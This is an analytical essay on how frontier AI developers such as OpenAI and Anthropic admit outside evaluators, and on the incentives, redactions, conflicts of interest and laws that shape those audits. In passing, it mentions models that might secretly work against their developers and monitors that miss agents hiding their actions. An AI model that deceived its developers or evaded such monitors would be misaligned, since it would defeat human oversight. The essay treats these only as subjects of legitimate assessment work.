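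Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. Transluce, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation in its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces Apollo's terms. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. The table compares these two pilots with the Hugging Face review.

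| | METR's Hugging Face review | Apollo's pilot | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inside OpenAI | Six days | Four months | Six weeks |
| Assessors | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redactions | The report notes those that mattered to its conclusions | OpenAI may request them for confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
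| Further limit | Covered mainly 7–13 July | Needs confirmation before publishing what employees say | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot. OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and a workspace. The assessors will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and the models' raw chains of thought (the working text they produce before answering). They can also read selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier runs. They may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

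Transluce says that it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too much. It works less well when the assessor doesn't know that something exists and so never asks for it, because then there is no refusal to publish.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more than the redactions. If Transluce found that such a model routinely deceived its users, it could not say so in its public report. The complete report would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also complain to the committee directly. That is better than reporting only to the managers who built the model, but the public would still depend on what the committee does.

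Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. The pilot is formally a six-week engagement without a fee, but under the theory it counts as the first round of a relationship, because Transluce could lose the fuller assessment.

Apollo has more time, but its work depends heavily on whom it may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only to employees on an approved list. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. She says interviews help assessors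 learn what they are missing.

OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, says the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Each ground could be legitimate in a particular case, but OpenAI itself decides whether it applies.

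Apollo also needs confirmation before it can publish what employees tell it. For example, if an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and gives it early notice of what its employees have disclosed.

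METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed limits, and it will be able to sample versions of the model from different stages of training. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October.

### Evaluators that sell their services

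The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies how models work internally and sells a platform for doing so. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In ANSI's terms, it seems close to a first-party audit. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might buy its assessor could have more influence over it than any fee would give.

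Anthropic has hired Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and has defended this by saying that the work is urgent and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also has a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's products to other businesses. NPR found no mention of the possible conflict of interest in either company's press release.

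The arrangement resembles that of accounting firms that sold consulting to the companies they audited. Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be the bigger worry here, since an unfavourable report on Anthropic's safeguards could make Anthropic's products harder for Accenture to sell. Accenture is large enough to have a reputation worth protecting, but safety assessment is a new and small part of its business, and its other clients might not leave over a lenient report on a chatbot's safeguards.

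### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on minimum conditions for their work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which several organisations have adopted voluntarily. Evaluators using it answer a list of questions about the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest, so readers can see how much time and access they had and what ties they had to the developer. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its pilot at OpenAI.

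One disclosure shows how the standard works in practice. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It received four and reduced the scope of its work accordingly. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A reader who knew only that an outside group had tested Astra would have had no reason to discount the result.

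AEF-1 sets a minimum of 20 business days, but SecureBio got 16 fewer. The standard binds the evaluators who adopt it, while developers control the models and the release dates. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A group that insisted on 20 business days might miss the evaluation, and the developer could turn to a less demanding evaluator. If every capable evaluator refused to accept less than the minimum, a developer would have to meet it or release the model without an outside test.

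The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, so some of the people who set the standard also work under it. Accountants, too, have long written much of their own ethics code. The conflict of interest is less troubling for a standard that requires disclosure than it would be for one that certified evaluators as independent.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood team that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that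 he believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

Balesni's account is similar. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get that access removed.

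OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation found a significant breach of trust that the researchers' open letter did not describe, but it did not say publicly what the breach was. METR declined to comment.

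The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee could break a rule on confidential information by giving an outside investigator something it needed. Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, an outsider can't tell whether the company applied a reasonable rule or used it as a pretext.

Colleagues may become more cautious in either case. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outside groups. An evaluator relies on employees to explain which records matter, much as a factory auditor relies on workers to mention an exit that is open only on audit days. An evaluator that is free to publish still finds less if employees keep quiet.

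Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. It had not done so by the end of November. METR's work on OpenAI's monitoring system appeared on 22 October, and OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors in November. But the new agreements control conversations more closely, at least for Apollo. An approved list shows employees more clearly whom they may speak to, which may protect some of them from the accusations that Korbak and Balesni faced. However, an employee who is not on the list must let the company know before sharing an awkward story in any detail.

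### Who decides what the public reads

According to an opinion column in Financial Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control by the company, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that also urged companies to rely on evaluators with full editorial control.

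OpenAI's agreement with Transluce gives Transluce editorial control, so OpenAI can't rewrite its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove the evidence behind them. If Transluce concluded that one of OpenAI's tests misses most cases of deception, and withheld the transcripts that prove this at OpenAI's request, readers would learn the conclusion and that something was missing. They couldn't check whether Transluce was right, and OpenAI could dispute the finding while knowing more than they did.

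Some redactions are necessary because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help people do it. The columnist, an investor and corporate adviser, suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold, and that the public version should record the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement. The pilots include part of this idea, since Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their conclusions. ORCAA's readers in 2021 could not expect that from HireVue's press release. But the company being assessed still makes the first request to redact, and the assessor must decide how hard to resist while hoping to be invited back.

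## Should AI auditors be embedded, engaged for years or brought in once?

The assessors at OpenAI have reason to hope for another invitation because their pilots last only weeks or months. A developer could instead employ its own internal auditors, admit outsiders as embedded evaluators with continuing access, engage an outside organisation for several years, or bring one in once before it releases a model. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, but not necessarily for long. Apollo's team, for example, will work inside OpenAI for only four months.

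The table compares the four arrangements on the assumption that the developer selects the auditor, as it does today.

| Arrangement | Access | Knowledge of the company | What bad news may cost the auditor | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit department | Potentially everything, if the board insists | Deepest | Promotion, or the job itself | Easy, unless a board committee controls appointments |
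| Embedded outside evaluators | Wide, with agreed exclusions | Grows over weeks or months | Future access, and the goodwill of other developers | Few qualified substitutes, but the developer controls the building and the accounts |
| Multi-year outside engagement | Whatever the contract grants | Grows over years | Renewal | Hard until the term ends, if the developer cannot cancel |
| One-off assessment before release | An almost finished model, often for days | Slight | The next invitation, if the evaluator wants one | Easy |

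### From the September pledges to signed agreements

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge, and NPR reports that he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

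The pledges left open how much control the developers would keep over the reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people who knew of the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and one idea was to have employees watch the embedded teams at work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over entire reports.

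Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. Reuters reported the main terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

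Anthropic is developing a three-tier system for evaluators, and only the top tier combines such wide access with the right to publish. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio is in the bottom tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. An evaluator who wants to move up must first write a report that Anthropic is willing to approve, so the prospect of promotion could have the same effect as the prospect of a renewed contract.

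The embedded evaluators still work for their own organisations. METR publishes its results, and Transluce reports to the OpenAI Foundation's board committee as well as to the public. OpenAI could screen Transluce's team in advance for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce's published terms include no rule about who can end the pilot early. In practice, any developer can remove an embedded team by disabling its accounts, although a contract could make that expensive or embarrassing.

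Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. An examiner works for the regulator, and the bank can't remove them for writing a critical report. METR's team has no such backing, because Anthropic invited it in voluntarily.

OpenAI's agreements are further from the original promise. Mowshowitz welcomes them but argues that they fall short of employee-level access, and Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under September's White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

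### How much a short visit can find

Before these pilots, most outside assessment took place shortly before a release. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of matters such as deception, offensive hacking and whether the model could help plan laboratory work.

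A short test suits questions that can be answered without knowing anything about the company, such as when a biologist judges a model's laboratory advice. It is much less useful for finding out whether staff ignored an alarming result last spring, or whether the monitoring system was running at the time. Even an evaluator with access to company records may not get the right ones quickly. Reuters reports that the team investigating the Hugging Face attack received a more complete set of transcripts only on its last visit to OpenAI, after pointing out gaps in the data. The team would have left without those transcripts if it had kept to the original two-day plan.

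An evaluator hired to test one model is also competing for work on the next, because developers release new models often and can choose from only a few capable evaluators. It therefore has most of a long-term auditor's reasons to be tactful but little of that auditor's knowledge. A true one-off auditor would have the advantage of having no future business to protect. To get that advantage, the developer would have to agree in advance not to use the same evaluator again, which would waste scarce expertise.

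### How longer access has worked so far

METR has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years, through separate projects rather than one long contract. Its largest recent project at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings and keep its access, at least for now. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. The findings came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which was about to go public.

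METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR learned a great deal from its greater access, but readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others to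 go faster.

METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. As in company audits, the threat of dismissal is likely to influence auditors most on such matters of judgement.

METR and Redwood have given first-hand evidence that concern about access affects what evaluators write. After OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face report, they edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings and praised the access they had eventually received. But Reuters reports that they also said the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. This concern goes beyond losing one client, because a harsh report on OpenAI might lead another developer to investigate its next incident alone.

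METR's work on AI-driven research was separate from its embedded team's work at Anthropic. The embedded team also works separately from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, so neither case yet shows how evaluators behave after years inside one company.

### Internal audit at an AI developer

An internal audit department checks whether a company follows its own rules and whether its safeguards work. At an AI developer, it should be separate from the safety team that designs those safeguards, or its staff would be checking their own work. Companies can staff internal audit in three ways:

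- In-house, with employees doing all the work.
- Co-sourced, with employees planning the audits and hiring outside specialists for some of them.
- Outsourced, with an outside firm running the audits for the company's management and board.

In-house auditors could in principle read staff messages and study the model designs that Anthropic keeps from METR, without raising the fear that they also work for a rival. They could examine a safeguard months before a release, when it is still easy to fix. But their employer controls their careers. They may also own shares in it, as employees of young technology companies often do. If an auditor's shares are worth 500,000 and an adverse report could knock 10 per cent off the price, an honest report might cost the auditor 50,000 even if no manager retaliated. The company could avoid this conflict of interest by paying its auditors entirely in cash.

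Co-sourcing, in which in-house auditors work with outside specialists, looks more promising for a developer because few audit departments could employ experts in biology, hacking and model training at once. The in-house auditors know which records to request, and a specialist who comes in for one audit has less to fear from managers. However, the specialist still depends on what the in-house auditors choose to pass on.

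Outsourcing changes who employs the auditors but leaves the developer as the client. Goodfire's work at OpenAI seems similar. Such work can help the developer, but outsiders should not treat it as a check made on their behalf. An evaluator also should not run a developer's internal audits and then publish an independent view of how well those audits work. US law keeps accounting firms out of their audit clients' internal audits for the same reason.

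Under any of the three options, it matters a lot who controls the head of internal audit. If the executive in charge of model development sets that person's pay, the head takes a risk by reporting a fault serious enough to justify a delay. Having a board committee appoint, pay and be able to dismiss the head would remove some of that pressure, provided the committee's members want to hear about problems. The committee could also have outsiders repeat a random selection of the internal audits, as Kofman and Lawarree's model suggests.

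Internal auditors can't do much to reassure the public, because their reports normally stay inside the company. Their value is in telling the board things that management might prefer to leave out.

### Assurance levels and conflicts of interest

Two outside audits can also deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) to make this clear to readers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

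Level 1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. In the near term, they want the leading developers to reach level 2, at which auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An evaluator who gets only a few days with an unreleased model probably can't go beyond level 1, because they have to take the developer's word that it will release the same version. Embedding an evaluator makes level 2 possible but does not guarantee it, especially if they can examine only one training run.

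Any audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days, because developers so often change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw it automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. A test before release would be one part of this continuing programme.

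To limit conflicts of interest, the proposal would make auditors disclose their financial relationships and would standardise the terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An open letter from evaluators, described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture would probably not meet the letter's condition because of its other business with Anthropic. KSL reports that METR uses tokens (units of model use) from developers for research and engineering as well as for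 evaluations, so METR might not meet Anthropic's condition if it is read strictly.

Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry. Someone who has just left a developer may have to judge their own past work or their friends. Someone who hopes to join one has a stake that rules about fees don't cover. Suppose an evaluator has a one-in-five chance of a job at the developer that would pay 500,000 more over several years. A harsh report that ended that chance would cost the evaluator 100,000 in expected pay, even if the evaluator's organisation charged no fee.

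Long cooling-off periods would exclude people whom such a small field would struggle to replace. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, and that its founder previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Barring people only from assessing their former employer would exclude fewer of them than barring them from all auditing.

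Several contributors to the Brundage proposal work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain work and influence if developers adopted it. This is a reason for caution about its case for more auditing, but less of a reason to doubt its proposed limits on conflicts of interest, which would restrict those organisations.

### How far the older evidence applies to AI

The best evidence for in-house auditors comes from RetailBrand, whose employees inspected its suppliers. RetailBrand had reason to want problems reported, and no factory manager could block an auditor's promotion. An internal auditor at an AI developer inspects their own employer, like a safety inspector on a garment factory's payroll. Neither of the two large factory studies tested that arrangement, so RetailBrand's results do not support internal audit at AI developers. A closer match to RetailBrand would be a hospital group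 that buys an AI service and sends its own staff to inspect the developer.

The evidence on long relationships transfers better to AI audits, although it conflicts. Familiarity seemed to weaken factory audits, while compulsory changes of audit firm seemed to harm company audits in Italy. Learning how a developer trains and monitors its models seems more like learning a company's accounts than checking a factory's fire exits, which favours engagements of years over ones of weeks. Some of what auditors learn will date quickly as models change, but knowing which team keeps which logs, and whose summaries leave things out, should stay useful for longer.

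The individual auditors could still change more often than the organisation. American audit partners showed no clear decline over terms of up to five years, but they worked under the threat of lawsuits and official inspections. AI evaluators face much less of that pressure, so five years may be too long for one person to lead the same assessment.

DeAngelo's argument that other clients keep an auditor honest applies poorly to a field with so few developers. It would apply even less well if evaluators embedded at one developer had to agree not to work at another at the same time, a measure that Reuters reports is under discussion. An organisation under such a ban would have only one client and nothing to compare it with. Separating teams within one organisation, as METR does at Anthropic, protects secrets and reduces independence less.

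Scarcity also gives the best evaluators some bargaining power. A developer that expelled METR would struggle to find an equally credible replacement, whereas a company in a large city can choose among many accountants. This protection will fade as more organisations learn to do the work, unless the rules on replacing an evaluator improve first.

AI evaluators may also be less likely than auditors in other fields to have a faulty audit exposed. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney two weeks later and measure the smoke again, but a model that deceives its users only in rare situations might do so for months before anybody noticed. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is hard to be sure test results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that results become more variable as evaluators move from single models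 to systems of many agents. If a fault emerges, the evaluator can often say, truthfully or not, that its tests could not have caught it.

### An invented case with three clients

Suppose an evaluator works for three developers, and each relationship brings it a surplus of 30 a year and is worth 300 today, as in the earlier example of company audits. The evaluator finds that the first developer's monitoring system misses most of its AI agents' attempts to hide what they are doing. An adverse report would make that developer 50 percentage points more likely to drop the evaluator. If the evaluator keeps quiet, there is a 5 per cent chance that the truth will come out and the other two developers will leave.

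If the first developer can decide each year whether to renew, reporting costs the evaluator an average of 0.5 × 300 = 150, compared with 0.05 × 600 = 30 for staying silent. A self-interested evaluator will therefore stay silent unless the chance of exposure exceeds 25 per cent.

Suppose the first developer has signed a five-year contract it cannot end, and the evaluator makes its discovery after one year. The surplus from the remaining four years, worth about 95, is safe. The other 205 still depends on whether the developer offers a second contract, so reporting costs half of that, or about 102. The evaluator still does better by keeping quiet. As the end of the term approaches, the cost of reporting rises back to 150. A guaranteed term delays the penalty for honesty but removes little of it as long as the developer can choose whether to renew.

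If the contract also rules out renewal, the evaluator loses nothing from the first developer by reporting the fault, while staying silent still has an expected cost of 30. It will therefore report the fault if the other two developers don't mind, but they may well mind, as METR and Redwood feared in the Hugging Face case. If a frank report makes each of them 10 percentage points more likely to leave, reporting costs the evaluator 2 × 0.1 × 300 = 60, and silence is again cheaper.

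Putting all three developers on fixed terms without renewal would solve that problem, but nobody could then punish a cover-up. Someone other than the developers would need the power to cancel an evaluator's contracts if it hid its findings. With four years left on each contract, exposure would cost the evaluator 3 × 95 = 285. Even at a 5 per cent chance of exposure, silence would have an expected cost of about 14, while reporting would cost nothing.

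A one-off evaluator could repeat some of the long-serving evaluator's tests without seeing its results, which would make a hidden fault more likely to come out. If the chance of exposure rose above 25 per cent, even the evaluator with yearly renewals would gain by reporting the fault, as long as the other developers did not hold the report against it. This seems a better use of short engagements than relying on them for the main assessment, because the one-off evaluator would not have to understand the whole company.

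A non-renewable term has drawbacks too. Accounting firms seem to put less effort into their last audit of a client, and the developer would have to teach each new evaluator how its systems work. Staggering the terms of two evaluators would reduce both problems, since the newer one could learn from the older one and check its final report.

To protect an evaluator like METR, which charges nothing, a contract would have to guarantee access rather than a fee. It would have to list the systems, records and staff the evaluator can reach and set a deadline for the developer to answer further requests. Otherwise a developer could keep to a five-year contract and still punish an adverse report by responding slowly for the rest of the term.

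## Who should choose and pay the auditors of AI developers?

An evaluator can ask for a contract that guarantees its access, but the developer can decline and look for a less demanding evaluator. A law could set the terms for every developer. By late November 2026, Illinois required audits of large frontier developers and California had set rules for the auditors, but both states let developers choose and pay their auditors.

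### What the rules say so far

Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the state followed California and New York in making large developers report on safety, but also required them to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance. The audits are yearly and begin on 1 January 2028. The act also sets rules on access for the audit and on publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

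The act makes each developer write and follow its own safety framework, so an audit of compliance partly tests the company against its own promises, and a company that promises little can easily pass. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have had auditors point out passages too unclear to test. *AI Audits*, a 2025 policy memo, describes that bill and how legislators dropped mandatory audits from drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

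In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 2029 only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls over its AI systems meet state law. Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack may not count as such a check. The law bars auditors from assessing their own earlier work and from having interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The auditor gives its report to the audited company and must list any important gaps in its access, but the law does not require anyone to publish the report.

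Legislators also weakened the bill's rule on auditors taking jobs with the developers they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from taking such a job within 12 months of completing the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the developer can write a lenient report and apply as soon as the audit is finished.

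The second law, SB 813, adds an optional higher grade, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors that show the state their expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An earlier draft barred an IVO from any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on that company. The final law keeps the ban on operational and management dependence but replaces the ban on financial dependence with a condition that financial relationships not affect the IVO's judgement. This allows a market in paid verification, but it also permits financial dependence, which gives an auditor the most reason to keep quiet.

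The European Union's AI Act does not require outside audits of general-purpose models. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice agree to include the results of independent evaluations and security reviews in their report on each model, or to explain why there are none. According to *AI Audits*, the code also provides that evaluators should be qualified, have adequate access and work without interference. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed the code by September 2025.

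The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter with very large online platforms and search engines. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell any in the 12 months after. Such a rule would have disqualified Andersen, which was paid to advise Enron on its partnerships. An auditor may audit the same company for at most ten consecutive years, and its fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish the report but may remove confidential material if it gives regulators the full version. But the company still selects its auditor, so a new auditor has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be rehired for the next nine years.

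On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor might face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

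| Rule | Is an outside audit compulsory? | What the developer or platform still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Which independent auditor to retain, and much of the framework it checks |
| California AB 1405 | No | Whether to have an audit, which registered auditor to use and for how long, and whether to publish the report |
| California SB 813 | No | Whether to use an IVO, which one, and the fee it agrees with the IVO |
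| EU code of practice | No, but signatories explain a missing evaluation | Whether to sign, and which evaluators to use |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yes, every year | Which auditor to use, for up to ten years, and what to propose as confidential |
| White House accord | No | Whether to keep to the accord at all |

### What California's experts recommended

A week after signing the two auditor laws, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In it, he also asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The group reported on 18 November. Its main advice was that the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment,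 according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

The group was more cautious about who should choose the auditor. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the group advised the state to license auditors, to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and to "consider" assigning evaluations itself. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, an evaluator, said that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Earlier testimony about such pressure had come second-hand from a legislator.

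The group also recommended a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service. A 10 per cent surcharge, for example, would add $100,000 to the cost of a $1 million audit and $300,000 to the cost of a $3 million audit. A developer free to choose between them would have another reason to buy the cheaper one. A charge based on the developer's size would raise the money without making careful audits more expensive.

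None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January.

Compulsory testing may also make companies less willing to learn from it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. The risk is greatest when the company can choose the assessor who decides what the minimum is.

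### Four ways to change who is in charge

Researchers and campaigners have proposed arrangements that change the auditor's incentives more directly. The table gives the typical version of each.

| Proposal | Who can dismiss the auditor | Who pays if the auditor misses a fault | Can the developer shop for leniency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed verifiers | The developer, while the state can revoke the licence | Mainly the victims, and the verifier if it loses its licence | Yes, among licensed verifiers |
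| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer up to the policy's limit, then the developer and the victims | Partly, by finding an optimistic insurer |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Mainly the victims, though the assessor may lose work from the fund | No, if the fund is independent |
| Public auditors or public assignment | The government | Mainly the victims | No, but it can lobby the government |

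### Licensed verifiers that compete for business

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who later joined California's expert group, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a market in private regulators. The government would set the required safety results and license private organisations to make sure developers achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these organisations. The non-profit Fathom has turned a related idea into model legislation, under which developers who volunteer for certification receive some protection from lawsuits.

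One argument for this approach is that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and a test written into law may be useless a year later. Private verifiers can hire specialists and change their methods quickly. A verifier that invents a cheaper or more revealing test can win business from its rivals, so competition should improve testing. If the developers it certified keep causing the harms that the government wanted to prevent, the verifier loses its licence.

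AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes state and federal schemes for auditing AI developers. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers retain licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Newsom signed California's SB 813 in September, though the essay describes the bill as a failure. Legislators had first removed its protection from lawsuits. An early draft presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it.

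Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* objects mainly that developers would choose and pay the verifiers in all the schemes it considers. It argues that verifiers would compete by certifying developers quickly and cheaply, as credit rating agencies competed for banks' business before 2008. Someone who buys a building usually wants it to have passed a strict fire inspection, because they would lose the building in a fire, but a business that buys an AI service may not mind a lenient safety certificate if strangers would suffer most of the harm.

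Supporters can reply that a verifier risks its licence by being lenient. In the earlier hypothetical example of an evaluator with three clients, an adverse report makes financial sense only if the chance of exposure exceeds 25 per cent. If exposure also costs the evaluator its licence, it loses all three clients, worth 900 in total, instead of two. An adverse report still costs it 150 on average, so the threshold falls to about 17 per cent (150 ÷ 900).

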